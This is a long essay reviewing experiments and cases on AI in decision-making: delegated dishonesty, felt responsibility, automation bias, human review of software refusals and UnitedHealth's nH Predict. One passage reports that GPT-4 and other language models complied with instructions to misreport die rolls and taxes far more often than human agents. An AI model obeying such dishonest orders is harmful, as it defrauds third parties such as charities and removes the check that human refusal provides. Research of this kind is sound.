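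Surveillance is a greater danger where software is involved. A company that wants to know its drivers' circumstances could phone them, or it could infer a relative's illness from repeated stops at a hospital, which is cheaper and doesn't require the family's consent. If the company asks instead, Leila can decline to answer. It should keep whatever she says out of her score and delete it when the arrangement ends, or drivers will learn to say nothing. Even then, drivers who are willing to describe their troubles will get more help than those who are not. A fixed number of penalty-free pauses each year, with no reason required, would protect drivers who would rather keep a father's illness private.

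### Discretion, and who does the caring

A support worker who is allowed to make exceptions may make them unfairly. Tronto calls the preference for people close to us parochialism. Suppose 100 drivers explain a family emergency in fluent French and 100 others explain one in halting French, and staff lift the suspension for 60 of the first group and 30 of the second. A crude cancellation rule would have treated both groups the same by suspending all 200 drivers.

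One reply is that software is biased too. Susienka mentions the COMPAS scores, which wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. This shows that removing discretion does not guarantee fairness, but not that discretion is fair. A better reply follows Held in using care to discover which facts matter and justice to apply them evenly. Once staff learn from the calls that many drivers cancel trips because of illness at home, the company can make this a ground for relief, tell every driver about it, and compare how often staff grant it to different groups. Some care theorists will dislike turning a sensitive response into another rule. The rule is still an improvement for the drivers with halting French, although it won't help people who never ask for relief.

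This attention is work, and organisations usually give such work to people with little pay or power. Tronto lists this among her warning signs, along with the division of care by class, gender and race. She also observes that institutions often save money by cutting the staff who deal with people directly and keeping the managers. A platform could easily satisfy a demand for more care by hiring an outside call centre, which would put its directors in the position of the employer who pays his cleaner the going rate. The call centre's workers, on short contracts, would listen to distressed drivers all day but have no power to lift suspensions.

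Tronto's proposal for home-care workers, who work alone in other people's houses, would also suit these support staff. Their employer should bring them together in paid time to compare cases, and give them a say in the rules they work under. She also wants institutions to name who must notice needs and who is responsible for meeting them, so that blame does not fall by default on whoever answers the telephone. In Leila's company, that would mean paying support workers to meet for an hour and find out how many suspended drivers are nursing a relative, and requiring the manager who set the 20% limit to attend.

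## Do people act worse or feel less responsible when AI decides?

The manager at Leila's company set the 20% limit and left the suspensions to the software. Critics suspect that people will ask a machine to do things they would not do themselves, or will feel less responsible for what it does. Psychologists and economists have tested both suspicions in experiments, but they have done much less to test Villegas-Galaviz and Martin's claim that distance weakens concern for the person affected.

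### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to observe ten die rolls in private and report the results. Each roll paid as many cents as the number reported, so an honest person made 35 cents on average and someone who reported ten sixes made 60. In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

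| Who reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants | 95% interval, Study 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | about 95% | 90–98% |
| A machine with explicit rules | State what to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% | 67–81% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Choose training data from an honest reporter, an occasional cheat or someone who always reports six | about 50% | 43–60% |
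| A machine with a goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% | 8–19% |

In Study 2, which had 801 participants, people offered a machine could report for themselves instead. About half used the machine, whichever kind they were offered, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in Study 1, so the pattern does not depend on forcing people to delegate.

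Köbis and colleagues explain it by the discomfort people feel when they see themselves as dishonest or look dishonest to others. Someone who rolls a two and reports a six has plainly lied, and writing the rule "if the die shows two, report six" spells out the same lie. But someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to name a false number. The machine works out how to get the money, and the person can say they only asked for a good return.

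People who give a machine vague instructions can usually tell what they are asking for, so the vagueness is a weak excuse. When the researchers showed the three sets of training data to a separate group, the group's most common prediction of each machine's behavior was correct. A participant who chose the data full of sixes probably knew what would follow, and so met the epistemic condition for responsibility. Vague instructions made people more comfortable with cheating without creating a responsibility gap.

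Moral cost does not explain everything in the table. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even with explicit rules, which leave nothing vague, and the researchers had not expected this. Perhaps writing a dishonest rule once is easier than telling a new lie after each roll. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so they inferred the moral cost from behaviour rather than measuring it.

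The 95% honesty rate is also unusually high. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) reports that between 40% and nearly 70% of people are fully honest in most experiments of this kind. With larger sums at stake, more people might have cheated in person, which would narrow the gap between cheating in person and cheating through a machine. The differences between the three kinds of machine do not depend on the 95% rate.

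Organisations often give software a goal. A welfare office director who might hesitate to write "refuse anyone whose payroll record still lists an old job" could ask a vendor to "reduce losses" and get the same refusals. The experiments make this worry more credible, but their participants knew which reports were false, and the money came only from a research budget. The director may sincerely believe that the software is catching fraud, and the refusals would hurt people who need to pay their rent.

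### Asking a person to cheat instead

A manager can also give a vague goal to a human subordinate. To test whether people request more cheating from machines than from humans, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both a machine and a human agent (Study 3). About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people requested more from machines (p = 0.12), and independent raters who read the instructions saw no difference either. However, each participant wrote both sets of instructions, so some may have kept them consistent.

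Study 4 did find a small difference. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then told a human or machine agent how much of it to declare for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machine agents to declare 82.9%. On earnings of $100, the Red Cross would receive about 74 cents less when the agent was a machine. The researchers point out that this could add up across a whole tax system, but the effect is tiny compared with that of replacing explicit rules with a dial.

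Co-author Zoe Rahwan says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions" and can lead them to request things they might not request from other humans. Study 3 does not support the second claim, and Study 4 supports only a weak version of it. Rahwan means people's distance from their own act, which differs from the kind of distance that Bauman and Milgram studied. In Milgram's experiment, a wall separated the volunteer from the person he believed he was hurting.

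The agents' behaviour differed far more than the instructions did. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time in the die-roll task and 61% in the tax task. The human agents complied 42% and 26% of the time, respectively, although obeying would have earned them a bonus. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the machine figures are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

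Many of the people in the experiments who received a dishonest order refused it, even though they lost money by refusing. A caseworker who thinks a new target is unfair can also refuse, or at least complain. If the office gives her work to software, it loses that check, even if the director is no more ruthless than before. In the same experiments, explicitly telling a model not to misreport the die rolls reduced its compliance with dishonest orders more than a general reminder about honesty did, which suggests a partial remedy.

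### Overseers with one option

People who supervise a machine may feel differently from those who instruct it. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people each supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest. The tenth flight crashed whatever participants did, and afterwards they rated their own responsibility.

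Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in the other groups. They also made better decisions in the first nine flights, but this is not evidence of greater skill. The researchers had made the AI perfectly accurate in those flights, so the only available action was always correct. Participants rejected that action in 22 of about 700 decisions.

People's sense of responsibility and the accuracy of their decisions did not differ significantly whether they had two, four or six actions to choose from. Removing bad options therefore did not seem to reduce felt responsibility as long as people still had some choice. It improved decisions only when no choice was left, and the human then contributed almost nothing.

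The paper is inconsistent about whether participants who felt less responsible held the AI more responsible instead. According to the abstract, judgements of the AI and its developer did not change between groups. In the results section, however, the effect is statistically significant for the AI but not for the developer, and judgements of the AI "varied more" with one action than with six. This is too unclear to support a claim that responsibility moved from the overseer to the AI.

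A person who can only click one button or do nothing has little control and is right to feel less responsible than someone with several workable options, so the lower ratings do not show a moral failing. The same is true of a caseworker with a useless "disagree" button. A drop in felt responsibility among people who could still have changed the outcome would have been more worrying, but the groups with two and four actions showed no such drop.

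The participants who gave these ratings also knew that no real drone had crashed. Nobody was injured, so the experiment tests how limited choice affects felt responsibility but not how it affects an overseer's concern for an injured person.

### Whether other people excuse the decider

A decision-maker can avoid blame by pointing to an AI system only if other people accept the excuse. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested whether they do. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Before choosing, some read advice from GPT-4 or from a person, which recommended either the selfish or the generous option.

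A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices and could punish the people who had made them. Each evaluator had 70 points, worth real money, and could spend up to 20 of them on each choice. Every point spent took three from the decision-maker. The average punishment for a selfish choice depended on the advice that came before it:

| Advice before the selfish choice | From a person | From AI |
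|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 points | 4.33 points |
| Be generous | 6.21 points | 6.03 points |

With no advice, the average punishment was 5.41 points. Selfish advice therefore reduced the decision-maker's punishment by about one point, or three points of income, while ignoring generous advice increased it. Whether the advice came from a person or a machine made no detectable difference. For selfish advice, the estimate is precise enough that a difference of more than about a third of a point is unlikely.

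Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 to 100. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, evaluators gave a human adviser an average share of 37.8 and an AI adviser 35.7. So people who followed an AI seemed slightly more responsible than those who followed a person. Leib and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and the difference was too small to affect punishment.

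This result counts against the idea that AI gives people an especially good excuse. But the decision-maker was free to ignore the advice, and evaluators never saw its wording and could not punish the adviser. A caseworker who has five minutes for a file, and whose manager dislikes overrides, is less free to ignore the advice, and the public might judge her more leniently.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, of how people assign blame for harmful AI decisions. In the first, simple explanations of the decisions did not affect how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. Blame for developers and users rose when the explanation openly referred to a characteristic such as race or gender. Blame for the machine did not rise, and depended mainly on whether participants thought it made sense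 to blame a machine.

The content of the explanation mattered more than whether there was one. This is reassuring for people who want explanations to expose wrongdoing, but an explanation of a system that discriminates by postcode would rarely be so incriminating. The studies also measure how much blame onlookers assign, which may differ from how much the developers deserve.

### When the system itself is opaque

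Few of these experiments compare an opaque system with a transparent one that does the same job. Protte and Mir Djawadi did, but they studied the people being checked rather than the people in charge. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result for money, knowing that an auditor might catch and penalise a false report. The researchers varied whether the auditor was a person or a machine, and whether the rules for checking were transparent or ambiguous.

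Participants overstated their rolls by similar amounts under both kinds of auditor when the rules were transparent, but by more under the machine when the rules were ambiguous. In that case, fewer people cheated a little, and behaviour moved towards complete honesty or the largest possible lie. Lies were also larger under the machine with ambiguous rules than under the one with transparent rules.

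Opacity can therefore change behaviour even when the machine's task stays the same. An agency that hides how its fraud software works to deter cheats might encourage some of them to cheat on a larger scale. But a participant who lies about a die roll has no power over anyone else's income, so the result does not show whether opacity makes officials care less about claimants.

Opacity can also mean hiding whether an AI made the decision, and this does not always make people behave worse. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports an experiment in which participants made decisions that affected one another's payoffs. Some did not know whether they were dealing with a person or with a language model to which that person had delegated the decision. Many people delegated when it was hidden, but this did not lower payoffs, which averaged 0.71 on the researchers'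 index, compared with 0.69 when participants knew they were dealing with a human. The paper also reports that people treated a model no less generously when somebody had chosen to delegate to it than when it had taken over at random.

Giving reasons can have its own drawback. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) asked 165 people in Moscow to respond to 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group answered without outside influence. The others first heard answers from a human majority, an AI system, or an AI system that added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. For 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers deliberately chose answers that went against common moral opinion.

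The researchers measured how far participants' answers were from the ones they were pushed towards, so a lower score meant more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. Giving reasons raised conformity with the AI to about the same level as with the human majority, but with around 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between those two conditions.

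Participants gave their answers aloud and also wrote them on a private form. In the group with the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, which suggests that people often went along with the majority only in public. In the group with the AI that gave reasons, 2.6% differed, and Venerina and colleagues conclude that participants in this group had really changed their minds. Some of them said in interviews afterwards that the AI had guided them but that the decision was still their own.

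If that is right, an AI system can influence a moral decision without making the person feel less responsible for it. A caseworker might be persuaded by the reasons given for a bad recommendation and sincerely believe she reached the conclusion herself. The evidence is fragile, however. The "AI" was a set of recordings played by an assistant, and the interviews are only illustrations. The paper also says the reference answers for its conformity score came from the group without outside influence, although the scripted answers were supposed to contradict that group. Another team should repeat the experiment with clearer scoring before anyone relies on the result.

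### Seeing the person affected

An experiment with real loans comes closest to the decisions that worry critics of opaque AI. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. In the main task, described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, they chose which of two unemployed borrowers should receive an interest-free $10,000 loan. An AI system rated one borrower low-risk and the other high-risk, and participants chose whether to see its ratings and, in many versions, its explanation.

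About 80% of participants asked for the risk rating, but only about 45% asked for the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to want the rating and less likely to want the explanation. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants whose pay was neutral. When explanations showed that the AI had penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it was more profitable.

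Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, with people avoiding a fact that would have made it harder to take the money. The difference between the two pay schemes almost disappeared when the researchers removed the borrowers' demographic details, which suggests that participants were avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than explanations in general.

Some people skip explanations because they underestimate their value. In a second experiment, where fairness and profit did not conflict, participants learned that an applicant's two-year gap in employment came from studying for a professional certificate. This made it more useful to know whether the AI had marked the applicant down for the gap, yet the amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. Such mistakes may help explain why fewer than half of participants in the main experiment asked for an explanation, but not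 why the terms of their bonus made a difference.

In the loan experiment, the AI's decisions were opaque partly because the deciders chose not to see the explanations. Even if a bank offered every loan officer a full explanation, some might prefer not to look, particularly if their pay depended on repayment rates. The bank could reduce that temptation by changing the bonus or showing the explanation automatically, but whether officers would then catch more wrong decisions would need to be tested separately.

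Even here, participants saw categories such as race and sex but did not meet the borrowers. A drone-warfare simulation in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* made the possible victims more vivid by reminding participants that mistakes could kill children. But the simulation was designed to make participants take the task seriously and did not compare those who received the reminder with those who did not, so it cannot show whether thinking about the victims changed how they used the AI's advice.

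None of these experiments measures how a caseworker's concern for a real claimant changes when an AI system comes between them. A welfare office could try to test this by randomly assigning some caseworkers to phone claimants before confirming a proposed refusal. If those caseworkers reversed more refusals, the reason might be greater concern or the facts they learned from the call. To tell these apart, the office would need another group of caseworkers who received the same facts in writing without calling the claimant.

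## Do explanations and human reviewers catch wrong decisions?

Reversing more refusals helps claimants only if caseworkers reverse the right ones. Suppose a welfare office's software proposes 10,000 refusals of housing benefit, and 400 of them are wrong. Caseworkers review every file and catch 30% of the mistakes, so 120 people get money they were entitled to and 280 still don't. But the caseworkers also overturn 2% of the 9,600 correct refusals, so 192 people receive a benefit they don't qualify for. The review therefore raises the number of errors from 400 to 472 (280 + 192).

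Whether review helps depends on how often the software is wrong (the error rate), what share of its wrong decisions reviewers reverse (the catch rate), and what share of its correct decisions they reverse (the wrongful-override rate). Review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × error rate > wrongful-override rate × (1 − error rate).

In the example, the left side is 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.012 and the right side is 0.02 × 0.96 = 0.0192. To break even, the caseworkers would have to catch 48% of the mistakes, or cut their wrongful overrides from 2% to 1.25%. With worse software, the same caseworkers would do more good than harm:

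| Wrong refusals before review | Wrong refusals reversed | Correct refusals reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 880 |
| 400 | 120 | 192 | 472 |
| 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |

The rule counts all errors equally, but an office may not want to. A wrongful refusal can make someone lose their home, while a wrongful payment costs the office some money. The review in the example prevents 120 wrongful refusals but causes 192 wrongful payments, so it is worth having if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment. Most people would probably say it is. Researchers can measure how often reviewers make each error, but how to weigh the errors is a moral question.

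### What explanations do to a reviewer's accuracy

An explanation should help reviewers reject an AI system's wrong answers and accept its right ones. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in an influential 2021 paper. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

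When explanations make caseworkers agree with the software more often, total errors can fall even as more people are wrongly refused. Suppose explanations persuade the caseworkers to trust the software more, so that they catch only 15% of its mistakes but overturn only 1% of its correct refusals. They now reverse 60 wrong refusals and 96 correct ones, which leaves 436 errors. The total has fallen from 472, which an office that looked only at that figure would call a success, but the number of people wrongly refused has risen from 280 to 340.

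Experience with an algorithm does not necessarily teach people to disregard its poor recommendations. In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe their own experiment, in which participants did not learn to do this even though they used the algorithm over several rounds and received an explanation of how it worked.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Explanations made no clear difference. Wilson and colleagues note that the meta-analysis found losses in decision tasks but gains in tasks where people created something, and that combining the two helped when the AI was no better than the people but hurt when it was better.

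The table above shows one way this could happen. As the software improves, a reviewer with fixed habits has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. The review's contribution therefore gets worse, but the total after review still falls from 880 to 268. Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes therefore does not follow.

The experiments in the meta-analysis are older than today's language models, which produce fluent reasons for almost anything. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in a 2025 preprint by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.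 Those doctors averaged about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others.

This is evidence of automation bias among trained people who were free to ignore the AI. However, the trial was small and had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may exist because one group received good advice on three cases and the other did not. The trial still shows that training and twelve minutes a case were not enough for doctors to make up for the bad advice.

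### Professionals advised by a biased system

People who work in hiring and lending might be harder to mislead about their own field. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well.

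Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- 460 professionals decided without AI.
- 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality.
- 477 received recommendations from a "generic" model, which used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

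The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so a participant could see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female".

Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, but with the generic model professionals tended to favour men and disadvantaged Italian applicants. They were equally likely to follow either model. In its own account of the research, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

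Yet the professionals often went against the model. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model, whether fair or generic. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Earlier research had found both, along with a tendency to follow advice that confirms what people already think.

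The professionals in this real case often overrode the advice, but their overrides did not amount to good review. They did not single out the discriminatory advice for rejection, and the advice still influenced them enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias.

Participants had said beforehand which kinds of applicant they favoured, and these preferences also affected their choices, about as much with either model as without one. A fair model therefore did not stop people from acting on their preferences, but it also did not help them do so more precisely, as the researchers had feared it would.

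The experiment does not show that professionals would be this careless with real applicants. Participants' choices were close to chance, which may mean that some were not trying very hard. They also had a financial reason to follow the generic model, because the information about gender and nationality made its predictions more accurate. In Chan's loan experiment, by contrast, participants were more likely to override the AI when explanations showed that it had penalised women, even though overriding it cost them money. Making a bias visible can therefore help, but it does not do so reliably.

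The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their job as representing their employer and said they would put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

### nH Predict and the nursing-home targets

An employer can also penalise reviewers who disagree with an AI system. Many older Americans receive Medicare, the public health insurance programme, through private plans known as Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth Group, the largest provider of these plans, bought naviHealth in 2020. One of naviHealth's products, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of earlier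 patients in a database of six million.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, investigated the nH Predict program in 2023 articles reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. They described the case of Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, but nH Predict estimated a stay of 15 days. A couple of days after those 15 days ended, her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying. She could not yet stand on the leg, and staff were moving her with a hoist.

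Millam's family appealed to the insurer and then to an outside review organisation, and lost both times. A judge later found that the insurer had given no good reason for stopping payment and ordered it to cover the treatment in full. By then Millam had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000. Two rounds of human review failed to correct the decision, though one case cannot show how often that happens.

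Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained suggest why naviHealth's case managers might hesitate to ask for more time. These nurses and therapists assemble a patient's records, run the algorithm and recommend whether to continue payment. In 2022, naviHealth set them a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected. In 2023, it reduced the margin to less than 1%.

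The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, together they could stay no more than 101. One case manager had 27 patients when the reporters visited. If each had a projected stay of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the target would allow fewer than five extra days. A single patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would put the case manager over the target, unless another patient left earlier than projected.

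Former case managers said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was fired in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She said her caseload had made her fall behind. She and two other former case managers said that most of their requests to extend a stay failed.

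UnitedHealth denies that it uses the algorithm to refuse care. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing in a lawsuit by patients and their families, the company says that physicians, not AI, made the disputed decisions. The families allege that the company forced its nurses and doctors to follow the algorithm's result exactly.

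UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account in more detail. About 2,000 care coordinators, apparently the same staff whom STAT calls case managers, are allowed to approve coverage but not to deny it. When they cannot tell whether a patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians with eight to twelve weeks of naviHealth training. The director reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

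Both accounts could be true. A physician may read a file before signing every denial, while the case manager who prepared that file is under pressure to end the stay on the projected date. The case manager speaks to the patient, and the physician depends on what she reports. Some physicians may not have read even her report. According to Ross and Herman, a supervisor told staff in 2021 that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was unaware of such complaints and that it trained physicians to read all the documents.

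The evidence for the targets is stronger than the evidence for their effect because it comes from the company's own documents. The company disputes how it used the 1% figure, but not that the figure existed. The claims about discipline come from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. Nobody outside the company knows how often its physicians depart from the projected date, so outsiders can't judge how much the physicians' review adds.

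A lawsuit against UnitedHealth may produce that evidence. The families sued in November 2023, and in 2025 a judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let two contract claims go ahead, about whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The *Order* of 9 March (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over performance evaluations and documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgement. STAT (2026) reported that the families had won access to the vast majority of what they asked for. The court has not ruled on whether the algorithm made coverage decisions. As of August, expert reports and the motions to certify a class were still to come (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

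The order does not require UnitedHealth to disclose the program's source code, rules or data, because the judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. Those claims depend on how staff used the estimate, which the families can investigate without understanding the computation. Several former employees told STAT that the algorithm was useful and that the problem was how managers applied it. If they are right, a model that was easier to understand would not have helped Millam much.

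It is also hard to say how many of the denials were wrong. The court's order cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But a higher rate could reflect stricter control of unnecessary stays, a long-standing problem in Medicare. Ross and Herman write that, according to federal records, patients eventually overturn most denials of skilled nursing care. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, though, so this does not give the error rate for those who did not.

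A stay that ends on the projected date does not show that the projection was right. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that "length of stay is not some biological variable". It also depends on whether patients have family to help them, a home they can get around in, and money to pay for more care. If earlier patients left because their money ran out, the algorithm may use their early departure to estimate how much care similar patients need. And if staff work to end new stays on the projected date and those stays then enter the database, the estimates will look more accurate than they are.

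### Conditions under which review has worked

Reviewers sometimes catch a system's mistakes. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A program showed them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

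The hotline staff could spot a score that made no sense because they also had the caller's report and the family's records. The doctors in Pakistan had independent information too, in the written cases, but many still made mistakes. The hotline staff may have done better because they did the same job every day and knew what a typical case looked like, but two studies in such different settings are not enough to confirm this.

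In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported results from a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two radiologists. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. The radiologists looked at the images themselves and decided which women to call back. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

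Reviewers also need the authority to change the result. Hotline staff could change it if a supervisor agreed, but a naviHealth case manager who wanted more days for a patient often had to persuade a physician who had never met that patient.

Reviewers need time to catch wrong decisions, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that time alone is not enough. The naviHealth case manager with 27 patients had 40 in one recent week, and said it was impossible to process all the information and call everyone properly.

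The case for removing penalties rests mostly on the naviHealth documents and on common knowledge of how people behave at work. Researchers could test it by giving reviewers the same files and paying only some of them for staying close to the algorithm's estimate. The payment might not change decisions in obvious cases, but it would probably affect doubtful ones, where a reviewer can easily persuade herself that the estimate is about right.

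An office can test whether its own arrangements meet these conditions. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) argues, like Green, that organisations should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that setting. The welfare office could obtain such proof by mixing 2,500 test refusals into the normal workload, after planting mistakes in 100 of them. Suppose the caseworkers reverse 60 of the 100 wrong refusals and 24 of the 2,400 correct ones. Their catch rate is then 60% and their wrongful-override rate is 1%. Applied to the original 10,000 refusals, these rates would reverse 240 of the 400 mistakes and 96 correct decisions, leaving 256 errors (160 missed and 96 new).

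How useful the test is depends on which mistakes are planted in the files. If they are all misspelt names and impossible dates, the caseworkers will do well and the office will learn little. Some files need an out-of-date payroll record that looks normal, so that a caseworker can find the error only by telephoning the former employer. The caseworkers also need to have their usual number of files that day.

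## Is an AI decision harder to account for than a human or bureaucratic one?

Caseworkers without software also make mistakes, and a welfare office could plant errors in their files just as easily. Anyone who claims that opaque AI widens an ethical gap is comparing it with whatever made the decision before, which may have been one person's judgement or a large office applying its own rules. Some philosophers and lawyers think AI does rather well in that comparison.

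### The charge of a double standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that critics hold software to a standard no person could meet. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but nobody can inspect the brain processes behind it, and her stated reasons may not be the real ones. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed in 2005 how easily this happens. They asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice and gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

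Zerilli and his co-authors conclude that people affected by a software decision should be told the main factors in it and how each one counted, which is roughly what a conscientious official would owe them. They favour a right to an explanation but object to demands for a system's inner workings. They criticise a 2018 House of Lords committee report that opposed using AI in decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could explain them fully. They fear that such a rule would keep accurate systems out of use while people who could not meet it either went on making these decisions. They want the standard to depend on what is at stake.

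People may ask less of human decision-makers than of AI because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, attributes this explanation to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues.

That would remove one reason for asking more of software than of people, but there are others. One is that people choose how software works, which they can't do for a judge's brain. Another is that everyday reasons can lack the detail needed to fix a fault. After Lion Air flight 610 crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, saying that the flight-control software "believed" the nose was too high would have been true but useless. Engineers needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which had failed.

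In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill does not dispute that AI can be as transparent as people. He argues that we know roughly what to expect from the hidden part of a human mind because it is much the same from one person to the next and has changed slowly. AI systems differ in their data, design and purpose, and they change fast. For example, a racist manager will probably discriminate in familiar ways, but a model may discriminate in new ones.

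Institutions rely on this familiarity. They bar officials from deciding a relative's claim because everyone knows how family loyalty works, but nobody would have thought to forbid classifying an animal as a wolf because there is snow behind it. Still, employers have known about racial bias in hiring for generations and haven't ended it. Hill's reply therefore gives good reason to test software for strange faults, but less reason to trust people.

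### Testing a model and testing a person

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, go further than Zerilli and argue that discrimination should be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a person. They accept that nobody can tell what a complex program will do by reading its code, but a lawyer with access can run it on a rejected applicant's file, change one feature and see whether the decision changes. A hiring manager cannot repeat his decision as if for the first time, and even an honest one may not know what he would have decided if that feature had been different.

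His past decisions may not reveal much either. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that has hired ten people for a job over five years, with twenty qualifications that might plausibly matter. If each qualification is either present or absent, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. The firm will hardly ever have hired one person and rejected another with the same qualifications.

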